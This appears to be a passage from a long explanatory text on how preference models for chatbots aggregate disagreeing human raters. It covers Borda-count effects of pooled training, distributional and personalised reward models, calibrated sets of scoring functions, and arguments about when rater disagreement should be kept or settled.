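Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general result about what pooled training computes. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the preference model's input. The rater's identity is one example, because the model sees only the message and the responses. With hidden context, the scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another one:

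Borda count of A = average of P(A over X) across the responses X.

The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a model that can assign any score to any response. When the model fits the data as well as possible, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, matches its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

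With only two responses, the Borda count agrees with the majority, but adding a third response can change that. Suppose the company adds response C, a badly worded version of B. The 60% rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
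| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although no rater has changed their mind and most still prefer A to B. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Here the change happens to favour the response with the higher average value, but only because B had a rival it could easily beat.

Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would rank first with 60%. Siththaranjan and his co-authors point out that voters have long had this incentive under the Borda count.

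They also identify a case in which pooling does no harm. Pooling ranks responses by average value if raters' departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same spread for each response. This might be roughly true if raters differ in many small, unrelated ways. It isn't true when some responses divide people and others do not, as with A and B.

A better analysis of the same votes cannot fix this in general. If the strengths in the example are reversed, the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0, while the 40% value A at 0.9 and B at 1. The vote is still 60 to 40, but A now has the higher average, 0.96 against 0.4. A method that uses only the votes must rank the responses the same way in both cases, so its ranking is wrong in one of them.

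Hidden context can also come from the instructions raters receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They tested preference models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful reply above a safe one 4% of the time. Training on both sets of choices raised this to 25%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response, so it could not replace the model trained on both.

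### What should a single score measure?

Shirali and his co-authors argue that if everyone must get the same chatbot, its training should aim at the average of what different types of user value. They start from the fact that choices reveal only differences in value. Adding 5 to the value a person places on every option would not change their choices, so a sensible rule for combining people's values should not depend on such additions.

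Some attractive rules do depend on them. One picks the response that is best for whoever likes it least. In the 60/40 example, that rule picks B, whose lowest value is 0.9, over A, whose lowest is 0. If we add 5 to both of the minority's values, the lowest value of A becomes 1, that of B stays at 0.9, and the rule picks A. The average does not have this problem, because the addition raises it equally for both responses. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's values avoid it. They take equal weights as the natural choice, since unequal ones would need a justification, but say that choosing the weights is a social and political question and that a policymaker might want to favour disadvantaged people.

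Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method for training a chatbot on choices without a separate preference model, misses this target too. DPO treats a vote share as though it came from one person with average values. But the Bradley–Terry curve flattens at both ends, so averaging people's choice probabilities gives a different answer from averaging their values first. With unlimited data, DPO also ranks responses by their Borda count.

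One of their examples concerns summaries. A third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short ones at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones. But users prefer medium summaries to each alternative 50.3% of the time, so DPO ranks medium first, although nobody strongly wants it. The margin is so small that a slight change in the users' values would reverse the ranking.

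The ranking also depends on which responses the company compares, as with C above. Shirali and his co-authors used answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to estimate what political groups valued. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top answer for 9%. So two companies could ask the same people about the same responses and train their chatbots towards different ones.

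### Repairs that keep one score

Aouad and his co-authors show that, under certain statistical assumptions, ordinary training computes a weighted average of raters' preferences that gives more weight to people who choose less predictably. The weight depends on P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that a rater picks A. This product is 0.25 for someone who picks A half the time and about 0.01 for someone who picks it 99% of the time, so firm preferences count for less than they would in a true average. The paper offers a correction that doesn't require knowing who each rater is.

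Their method, the Sign Estimator, changes the training penalty so that the model learns to rank the more popular response first in as many comparisons as possible, rather than to match vote shares. If people's values are spread symmetrically around the average, the more popular response in each pair also has the higher average value, so the method recovers the right order. But in the 60–40 case the values are lopsided, and the Sign Estimator would follow the majority and still choose A.

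Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each a chatbot prompted with a real person's survey answers. Ordinary training disagreed with the group's average preference on about 12% of comparisons, and the Sign Estimator on 8%, even though the simulated values were not exactly symmetric. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* reports that the method also predicted preferences more accurately than ordinary training on real human-feedback datasets. That is encouraging, but real raters' choices do not reveal their average values, so whether the method had found those values could be checked only in the simulation.

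As another repair, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues propose recording raters' decision times along with their votes. They show that under a standard model of decision-making, in which people with stronger preferences tend to decide faster, this can make it possible to recover the average preference from anonymous choices. However, a careless rater who clicks quickly could look like someone with a strong preference.

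Shirali and his co-authors considered asking one person of each type about every pair. The odds that they all choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of their individual odds. The logarithm of those odds is the sum of the differences in value that each type sees between A and B, which equals the average difference multiplied by the number of types. So the unanimous comparisons are enough to recover the average. But with more than three types, any method that trains the chatbot directly and reliably recovers the average must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate preference model for each type and average their scores, which costs more and requires the company to know the types.

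### Trained models and divided votes

These results describe ideal models with unlimited data. Zhang and his co-authors, whose *Diverging Preferences* traced the causes of split votes, also trained real preference models on their two collections and tested them on 500 new pairs from each.

In the second collection, raters scored every response from 1 to 5. A model trained on the combined scores put the two responses in a pair an average of 1.57 points apart when no rater had rejected the majority's choice. The average gap was 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. The model therefore scored strongly divided pairs more like agreed pairs than like ties.

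The researchers then checked whether a small gap could at least indicate that raters were divided. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair chosen at random, a good detector would nearly always give the divided pair the smaller gap, and guessing would do so half the time. The Bradley–Terry models did so 44–49% of the time. Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority's made no real difference.

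*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging leaves a preference model unable to tell unanimous raters from evenly split ones. In principle, a model fitted to every vote could tell these apart, because a unanimous vote should produce a much larger gap between the two responses' scores, but it could not tell an even split from shared indifference. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained failed to distinguish even unanimous raters from split ones, perhaps because each pair had only three to five raters and the models had to judge new pairs from their text alone. Models that output a distribution of scores were better at detecting division.

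Chatbots that judge other chatbots have the same weakness. In the first collection, a chatbot judge picked a winner for 74% of the pairs that raters disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. A company that replaced its raters with such a judge would see even less of their disagreement.

### Whose judgments a majority label drops

A majority label does not always reflect a clear majority. In one collection that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines, two experts judged each item and disagreed on 50.1% of them, so the labels for those items depended on a tie-breaking rule.

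Even when there is a clear majority, some raters are outvoted far more often than others. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) made an early attempt to measure this in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, using three collections of labels for hate speech, sentiment and emotion. They calculated each rater's kappa with the majority label. For disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. About a third of the 1,481 sentiment raters also agreed very little with the majority. The researchers acknowledge that some of these raters were probably careless.

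In the sentiment data, White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, and Black raters had 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the groups overlapped almost completely. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. As in the later studies of demographic traits, knowing someone's group does little to predict whether their view will be lost in the majority label.

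In a study of safety labels, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules that flagged conversations the majority had called safe. A model trained on the majority labels would not learn that those groups saw harm there. But the study's method could only add reasons for calling a conversation unsafe, so it could not reveal groups that found the majority too strict.

Picking a single winner can also discard responses that most raters would accept. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants judged all three. On a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a response about office practicalities, and two also accepted one about the tension between national language and company norms. At least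 two responses won majority support on 79% of the prompts.

The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Raters marked 65% of all responses acceptable, and if they had assigned those approvals at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study shows that people often accept several answers when the form allows it, but not that they agreed about which ones.

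A preference model need not discard the second-best response altogether, since it would keep a score for it. But no score means "good enough", because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, and two excellent responses can differ by the same amount as two dreadful ones.

### The case for averaging

For many tasks, averaging raters' judgments removes mistakes, but it doesn't help where raters firmly disagree. If three raters each get a factual comparison right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. Pooling every vote also works, because scattered mistakes shrink the gap between two responses without reversing their order.

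Averaging also lets a company train a preference model without knowing who its raters are or collecting enough choices from each to model them separately. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that raters cannot be sorted into groups when they are anonymous and may each supply only one comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the Bradley–Terry model as useful because it makes training simple, without claiming that it captures every way preferences vary. Averaging produces one number per response, which developers can use directly to train a chatbot that has to answer everyone.

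That number is often close to the right one. Shirali and co-authors simulated users who wanted long, short or medium-length texts, and trained an ordinary preference model on their pooled choices. The model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the users' average values. Training only on comparisons where all three types of user agreed raised this to 93.9%. DPO reached 67.4% when trained on the pooled choices and 71.7% when trained on the unanimous ones, so most of its errors came from something other than ignoring the differences between users.

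Counting choices instead of strength of feeling also limits any one person's influence. Siththaranjan and his co-authors warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If the company asked raters how much they cared and averaged the answers, a few people could outvote everyone else by naming enormous numbers. A plain vote gives no extra weight to people who exaggerate, but it also keeps the 40% who think A is worthless from showing how strongly they feel. This advantage does not settle whether a plain vote is fair to the 40%.

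## How can a preference model represent disagreement?

A preference model that gives each response one score cannot show how people differ over it. In the last section's example, 60% of raters valued response A, the advice to write back calmly, at 1 and response B, the advice not to answer, at 0.9, while the other 40% valued A at 0 and B at 1. Researchers have designed models that keep more of this information, and the designs differ in what they need from raters.

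| What the model produces | What raters have to supply |
|---|---|
| A mean and a spread for each response | Choices between responses, plus rough quality labels |
| A full distribution of scores for each response | Ratings on a scale, or choices between responses |
| A set of scoring functions that divide as raters do | Several votes on each pair |
| A separate score for each rater or kind of rater | Many choices from each person, under a code for that person |

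### A mean and a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that pooled training follows the Borda count, also proposed distributional preference learning. In its simplest version, the model gives each response a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely people's values for it vary. It treats each value as a draw from a bell curve, so

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

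where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In the example, A's values have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49, while B's have a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A model that recovered these figures would show that people disagree about A far more than about B.

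The researchers first tried this on simulated choices among options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone agreed about the options below 0.8, but half of the simulated people valued each higher option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The model correctly gave wide spreads only to the higher options. The researchers then used the collection in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They calculated the share of the variation in value that came from differences between responses rather than disagreement about the same response. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices, 0.77 for the harmlessness choices and 0.53 for the two combined. So the model detected that the combined data mixed two questions, although the choices weren't labelled by question.

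However, choices between pairs don't determine the size of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number changes none of the model's predictions. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the formula predicts that 76% of raters will choose A. It makes the same prediction if the means are 10 and 0 and both spreads are 10. More choices cannot settle which version is right, so a spread of 2 means nothing by itself. The shares that Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated are unaffected because they are ratios.

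Fang and colleagues fix the scale with anchors, which are labels that say whether a response reaches each of two quality thresholds. Suppose "acceptable" means a value of at least 0 and "good" a value of at least 1. If 50% of people find a response good, its mean must be 1. If 84% find it acceptable, 0 must lie one standard deviation below the mean, because 84% of a bell curve lies above that point. The spread is therefore 1. If only 69% found it acceptable, 0 would be half a standard deviation below the mean, and the spread would be 2. In general, with thresholds t₁ and t₂,

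σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + σz₁,

where z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals the shares of people who put the response above each threshold. One threshold would give only one equation for two unknowns.

In a simulation where the anchors came from people's true values, the model recovered both the means and the spreads. But existing datasets of real choices rarely include anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with another preference model or with chatbot judges. The spreads therefore depend on machine-generated labels as well as on how raters differ. The researchers also discarded pairs with evenly split votes, where raters disagreed most.

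The anchors improved some results. Among the larger models trained on the MultiPref collection, an ordinary one picked the better response in 72.6% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of preference models. A model with spreads but no anchors scored 78.3%, and the anchored versions scored 81–83%. All of them scored 60–61% on a test made from people's own choices. By itself, the preference model that supplied one set of anchors scored 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on the other test, so the anchored models may have improved by copying its judgments rather than by representing disagreement better.

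A bell curve shares a fault with a single score. Because the curve is symmetric, the model predicts that A will get more than half of the votes only if A has the higher mean. If 60% of raters choose A, a model fitted to their votes must therefore give A a higher mean than B, even if people value A less on average.

### A distribution with several peaks

A bell curve for A would also be highest near 0.6, a value that no rater gives it. A model could represent the two camps if its distribution allowed one peak at 0 and another at 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a version that gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives one to each step of a rating scale. These distributions can have several peaks, but training may not produce them. In the 2026 method, training on a chosen and a rejected response pushes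 the chosen one towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, to model the distribution of scores without fixing its shape in advance. A language model first turns the request and the response into a list of numbers. A smaller network then starts from a random score and uses those numbers to remove the randomness in ten steps. Different starting scores can lead to different final scores, and 32 runs approximate the whole distribution.

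To train the network, the researchers add random noise to a real rating and have the network predict the noise. Their main model learned from 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. A second version learned from 273,000 pairs of responses in which one had been preferred. These pairs had no ratings, so the researchers invented target scores that were always one point apart, which set the scale by their own decision rather than by evidence from raters.

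The researchers compared the main model's distributions with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the ratings of 43% of responses differed by at least two points. The model's scores would have to move an average of 0.80 points to match the human helpfulness ratings, compared with 1.03 for a simple rule that predicts the same overall mix of ratings for every response. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02, but the simple rule did better on the two other measures of distance. The model had therefore learned something about which responses divide people, though the evidence is clearer for helpfulness than for correctness.

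The model also produced several peaks more often when people disagreed more. It did so for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 56% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. But several peaks are weak evidence that people disagreed about a particular response. These figures imply that about 53% of responses with several peaks had ratings at least two points apart, compared with 43% of all responses.

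On standard tests of picking the better response, the model averaged 66.2%, compared with 62.3% for a single-score model trained on the same ratings. The best single-score model in the comparison still scored higher, at 76.9%, probably in part because it was trained on far more data.

Even a perfect distribution for each response leaves out which people gave which values. The model draws scores for A and B separately. In the example, A's score is 1 in 60% of draws and B's is 0.9 in 60% of draws. If we split ties equally, A wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 48% of the time. A gets 60% of the real vote, because the people who value A at 1 are the same people who value B at 0.9.

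### A set of functions that match the vote

A model can keep these links if it contains several complete scoring functions, each of which ranks all the responses. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of functions that score A above B equals the share of raters who prefer A. If some functions count for more than others, the share is the total weight of those that favour A. The error of a set is

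average over pairs of (share of functions favouring A − share of raters preferring A)².

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B and 30% prefer B. A set of ten equally weighted functions is calibrated on this pair if seven score A higher and three score B higher. If eight scored A higher, the squared error would be (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. A single function has to score one response higher than the other, so its squared error is at least (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

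The advantage is clearer with a third response, C. Suppose seven functions rank the responses A, B, C, and three rank them B, C, A. Then A beats both B and C by 70 to 30, and B beats C by 100 to 0. If raters vote the same way, the set matches all three results. A Bradley–Terry model can't match them all, because it has to give B and C equal scores to predict 70% for A against each. It then predicts an even split between B and C.

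Calibration does not require a function for every rater. If a company could copy the complete rankings of ten randomly chosen raters, the expected error on any pair would be at most 0.5 × 0.5 / 10, or 0.025. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows only in inverse proportion to the error a company will accept. They also prove that no method can quickly find a perfectly calibrated set of functions in every case, even for a single request with known vote shares, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

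They therefore build an approximate set one function at a time. If the first function favours A on the 70–30 pair, it overstates A's support by 0.3, and training pushes the next function towards B on pairs like this one. They recalculate all the weights after adding each function. The method needs several votes on each pair but no information about who cast them.

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight functions on each of four collections, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new requests, two to four functions were enough to get a lower error than any single function could, and the gains tapered off after about six. The functions also ranked responses differently from each other. But the experiment compared them with a single function that only picks a winner. A Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares predicts percentages, so it could also match a 70–30 vote, and the experiment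 doesn't show how much better the sets would do than such a model. In one of the four collections, the raters were ten other preference models instead of people.

Having few votes also limits what the method can learn. If people in general split 70–30 on a pair and four of them vote, even a perfectly calibrated set will have an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 / 4, or about 0.05, when compared with those four votes.

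The functions may not match the views of real groups, because different sets of functions can produce identical votes. If five functions rank the responses A, B, C and five rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if five rank them B, A, C and five rank them C, A, B. But B is the top choice of none of the functions in the first set and half of them in the second. Even with unlimited votes on pairs, a company could not determine which set describes its raters. Halpern and colleagues accept this and look for any calibrated set. To learn people's favourites, they suggest asking raters to rank several responses or pick the best one.

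### A score for each rater

A company that records who made each choice can predict individual raters' choices, not only the totals. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment, much as a film service predicts how a subscriber would rate a film. A user then specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries, because two juries with the same make-up can reach different verdicts.

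A model that predicted each person's toxicity ratings was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that made one prediction for everybody. Modelling individuals also reduced the error in predicting the average rating from 0.41 to 0.27. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the classification of 14% of comments changed, though this doesn't show that the new classifications were better. A jury chosen by gender or race may differ little from a random one, since these traits predict individual ratings poorly. If the dataset recorded who had been harassed, a company could reserve jury seats for those people instead.

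Jury learning can only draw on people who labelled the training data. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, extend the idea to new people. Their model summarises a person's choices in a hidden variable, z, and then scores each response for someone with that z. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A over B, for a person with z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, z) − r(B, z))).

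One network estimates z from several choices by the same person, and another learns the scores. Training adjusts both networks together, rewarding accurate predictions of the person's choices and penalising estimates of z that are far from a standard starting distribution.

One choice is rarely enough to identify a rater's type. Suppose 40% of raters are cautious about advice to contact a harasser and 60% are not, and everyone chooses in line with their type 80% of the time. A rater who makes one cautious choice has odds of 2/3 × 0.8/0.2, or 2.67, of being the cautious type, which is a probability of 73%. After three cautious choices, the probability is 98%. If only two of the three are cautious, it is 73%. The actual method allows for many more types, so it may need more choices to distinguish them. It also estimates the uncertainty in z, which it uses to pick the most informative questions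 for a new person.

Poddar and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones by 10–25% on language tasks with conflicting preferences. They also found that choices don't show how large one person's scores should be compared with another's, so they put everyone's scores on a similar bounded scale. This helps with training, but it builds in the untested assumption that people's preferences are about equally strong.

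Other methods of this kind include PAL, first released in 2024, which aims to personalise scores with less data, and swap-guided preference learning, from 2026. All of these methods need several choices linked to the same person, so a company with anonymous votes, or only one vote per person, cannot use them.

### Can a chatbot predict how people will divide?

Collecting so many human judgments is expensive, so a company might instead ask a chatbot to estimate what share of raters would choose each response. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared ordinary chatbots, with and without instructions to reason step by step, with reasoning models trained on problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics.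 They tested 60 set-ups in all, varying the size of the model and how they asked the question.

Asking chatbots for a percentage worked much better than asking them ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Step-by-step reasoning helped the ordinary chatbots, but the reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on items that strongly divided people, winning only 18% of the comparisons. For divided pairs of chatbot replies, the predicted share was off by an average of 27 percentage points for ordinary chatbots without step-by-step reasoning, 20 with it and 24 for the reasoning models. In a sample of 40 cases, the reasoning models' output usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the ordinary chatbots' output took people's different backgrounds into account.

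None of these averages is good. The researchers had selected items on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters, so a model that always answered "50%" would never have been off by more than 17 points. Small models trained on thousands of human labels were off by 9–11 points on the divided replies, but always answering "50%" could have produced a similar result. On a random sample of replies, the same small models were almost unable to predict which pairs would divide people (correlations of 0.00 and 0.02). The best chatbot set-up reached 0.23. For hate speech, one of the small models reached 0.55, ahead of every chatbot, so human labels can teach a model to recognise some kinds of disagreement. The study's chatbots were from the generation of DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, and current ones may do better.

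### A split does not show its cause

All four designs can represent a 70–30 vote, but none can be used to work out from the vote alone why people disagreed. In distributional preference learning, the spread of estimated scores can widen because raters differ, because their instructions differ, or because they make random mistakes. In the combined data on helpfulness and harmlessness, part of the spread came from mixing answers to two different questions. A company that saw only the spread could have mistaken this for a conflict of values.

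The width of a distribution can also reflect the model's uncertainty. Wang and colleagues tested their diffusion model on mathematics problems, where each answer is either right or wrong. Its accuracy in picking correct answers rose from 51% to 57% when they left out the 30% of problems on which its score distributions overlapped most. The overlap indicated that the model might be wrong, not that people disagreed about the mathematics.

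By definition, pairwise calibration does not distinguish mistakes from opinions. If 10% of raters misread a factual question, 10% of the functions should rank the false answer higher. Halpern and colleagues show that a company can remove functions that disagree with raters unusually often, though this makes calibration somewhat worse. But it could also remove functions that reflect rare knowledge, since those could disagree with raters just as often.

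Models of individual raters can separate some errors from lasting differences, because a careless click does not help predict a person's next choice. Consistent mistakes are harder to separate because they do help predict it. Suppose Ines marks replies harmful when they advise someone to answer a harasser, and another rater marks the same replies harmful because he is mistakenly judging the harasser's messages rather than the chatbot's reply. If the model has only their labels on those replies, it will give both raters the same z. It could distinguish them once they rated a reply that advised someone not to answer, which Ines would mark safe and he would still mark harmful. Even then, the labels would show only that the two raters differ, and someone would have to ask them why.

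## When should disagreement be kept, and when should it be settled?

A company that knows its raters are split 60–40 still has to decide what its chatbot will say. It can keep the disagreement in its records, in its preference model or in the chatbot's replies, and a reason for keeping it in one place may not apply to the others. The right choice depends on what the company wanted from its raters. A dissenting label is probably a mistake if the company asked them to apply its own rules, but it is part of what the company wanted to learn if it asked them what they think.

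### What are the raters for?

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment, labelling items as the designers would if they had the time. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, in which case who they are makes their decision a reason for the company to act, even if the company disagrees. Each role calls for different raters and a different response to a divided vote.

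| Role | Whom to recruit | What to do with a 60–40 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Treat the split as noise, which the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Look for the right answer, often by majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Keep the percentages, because they are the finding |
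| Authority | A random, representative sample | Follow a fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne doubts that a single rater could have any authority. But a group of raters might have some if the company chose them at random from the population and agreed to accept their decisions, as if they were a small legislature.

Companies have treated raters in more than one of these ways. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences. They chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them. That year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as treating them as a source of evidence. Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of both. A company might recruit raters to represent the public and then drop those who disagree with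 its staff. Or it might advertise its raters' independence while keeping control, so that it seems to share the blame for harmful replies when it doesn't.

Even when raters supply evidence about a fact, the majority may not be the best guide. Suppose we start at even odds on whether writing back would make things worse, and ten raters then vote 6–4 that it would not. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the vote multiplies the odds in the majority's favour by 1.5², so the majority is 69% likely to be right. A more reliable minority can also outweigh the majority, as the Dawid–Skene example showed.

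Coyne recommends dividing a judgment into parts and deciding the raters' role in each. Raters can supply evidence about whether writing back tends to bring more messages, because that is a factual question. For the tone of the reply, Coyne favours the designers' judgment, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. If reasonable people keep disagreeing about how much risk a chatbot may suggest to a frightened person, and no standard settles it, Coyne thinks raters cannot be supplying evidence. The decision must then go to either the designers or a representative group with the authority to make it.

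### Inviting opinions or imposing a standard

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call instructions descriptive if they invite raters' own views and prescriptive if they ask raters to apply one stated view. To compare the two, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had all three label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

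| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Asking people to apply criteria made a difference only when the criteria were detailed. Without guidance on particular kinds of post, raters seem to have relied on their own views. The high agreement in the third group shows that people can apply a rule consistently whether or not they agree with it.

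Röttger and colleagues think the better approach depends on what the labels are for. Researchers who want to know what people find hateful need descriptive labels, and may need dozens or hundreds of raters per post to represent a population. A social media company that has to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels. Röttger and colleagues object to leaving the choice unclear, because the labels then neither survey opinion properly nor apply one standard.

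Prescriptive instructions make sense when raters are meant to apply someone else's judgment, but that judgment doesn't have to be a designer's. A representative panel could write the rules for hired raters to follow.

### Can two people disagree without either being wrong?

Suppose Ines finds the tone of a reply pleasant and Paul does not. Their disagreement may be faultless. Kölbel's *Faultless disagreement* defines this as a case where one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. He thinks this seems most clearly possible in matters of taste.

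The idea is harder to defend than it looks. If the tone is pleasant, Paul believes something false, and that sounds like a mistake. Saying that each of them is describing only their own reaction makes the disagreement disappear, as the philosopher John MacFarlane points out in *Relativism and Disagreement*. If "apples are delicious" means that they taste good to me, you don't contradict me by saying that they don't taste good to you.

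MacFarlane's solution is that the accuracy of such a claim depends on who assesses it, as he also explains in his notes on Baghramian and Coliva's *Relativism*. "Licorice is tasty" can be accurate as assessed by someone who likes licorice and inaccurate as assessed by someone who does not. If one of them says licorice is tasty and the other says it is not, they really disagree, because neither can regard both claims as accurate. Yet each claim is accurate by the standard of the person who made it.

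Schafer (2011) argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that the kind of faultless disagreement we find in matters of taste is compatible with there being facts about them. If so, a company cannot infer that a question has no right answer just because neither rater was at fault.

In rating tasks, disagreements about tone, length and layout are the most likely to be faultless, and they often divide votes. But the rating form can turn a matter of taste into a question of fact. If it asks which tone the woman would prefer, Ines or Paul may be wrong, and she can correct them. A forecast of what the man will do is never a matter of taste. The values involved in judging harm are harder to classify. Crispin Wright observes in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) that people readily apply the idea of faultless disagreement to food and comedy, but only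 some apply it to ethics.

Cercas Curry and colleagues warn that researchers who call hate speech subjective treat every view of racism or sexism as equally valid. They think a society's shared norms determine whether a statement contains a stereotype, but only the person hearing it can say whether it offends them. A rater who agrees that "women need to be protected" may take no offence and fail to recognise the stereotype. If the company records that rater's label as just another opinion, it hides the fact that someone else noticed the stereotype and this rater missed it.

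Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest labelling offence and stereotypes separately, and letting raters say when they lack the experience to judge an item. This would not settle every disagreement, because norms are unclear in borderline cases and differ between communities. The researchers also admit that it may be impossible to know which raters are competent. But separate questions would also help with Ines and Paul, because the company could ask how likely the advice is to bring more messages, and then how bad that would be. On the first question, at least, it would have no reason to treat their answers as equally good.

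### What does a company lose by suppressing disagreement?

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that disagreement can matter even when a question has a right answer. In their view, a company that suppresses relevant disagreement without good reason both treats people unfairly and loses knowledge. It can do this by taking a majority vote, recruiting people who think alike, or publishing the final labels with no sign that anyone dissented.

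In one of their examples, people are testing an AI system for privacy risks. One tester knows of another dataset that someone could combine with the system's output to expose private information. The others don't know about it and see no risk. Whether the attack would work is a matter of fact, and the lone dissenter is right, but a majority vote would discard her warning. Disagreement among doctors labeling clinical data can also be informative, although the task looks objective.

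Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on several lines of research to explain why dissent can help. People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and are less likely to make the same mistakes. People who expect a challenge prepare better reasons, and opponents look for evidence the other side would not have sought. Disagreement is also evidence about reliability, so someone who learns that raters were divided over a certain kind of post should be less confident in how a model trained on their labels classifies such posts.

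Dissent has to be relevant to bring these benefits, and Fazelpour and Fleisher say that not every minority view deserves to be kept. Differences in background help most when a task is complex, uncertain or dependent on local knowledge, and may add little to routine work. The company should look for people with a relevant standpoint, not just members of the relevant group. Those people need to exchange reasons in a setting where dissenters feel free to speak. Discussion takes time and can cause friction, so the company might arrange it only where it would help most, or ask raters to write down their reasons and respond to someone else's.

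Much of this research is about people who talk to each other, but most raters work alone, so it gives less support to simply storing a divided vote. In the privacy example, the company benefits only if someone reads the tester's explanation, and her colleagues will probably agree with her once they have read it. Keeping a record of a disagreement is often the best way to settle it correctly later.

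### Six ways to act on a divided vote

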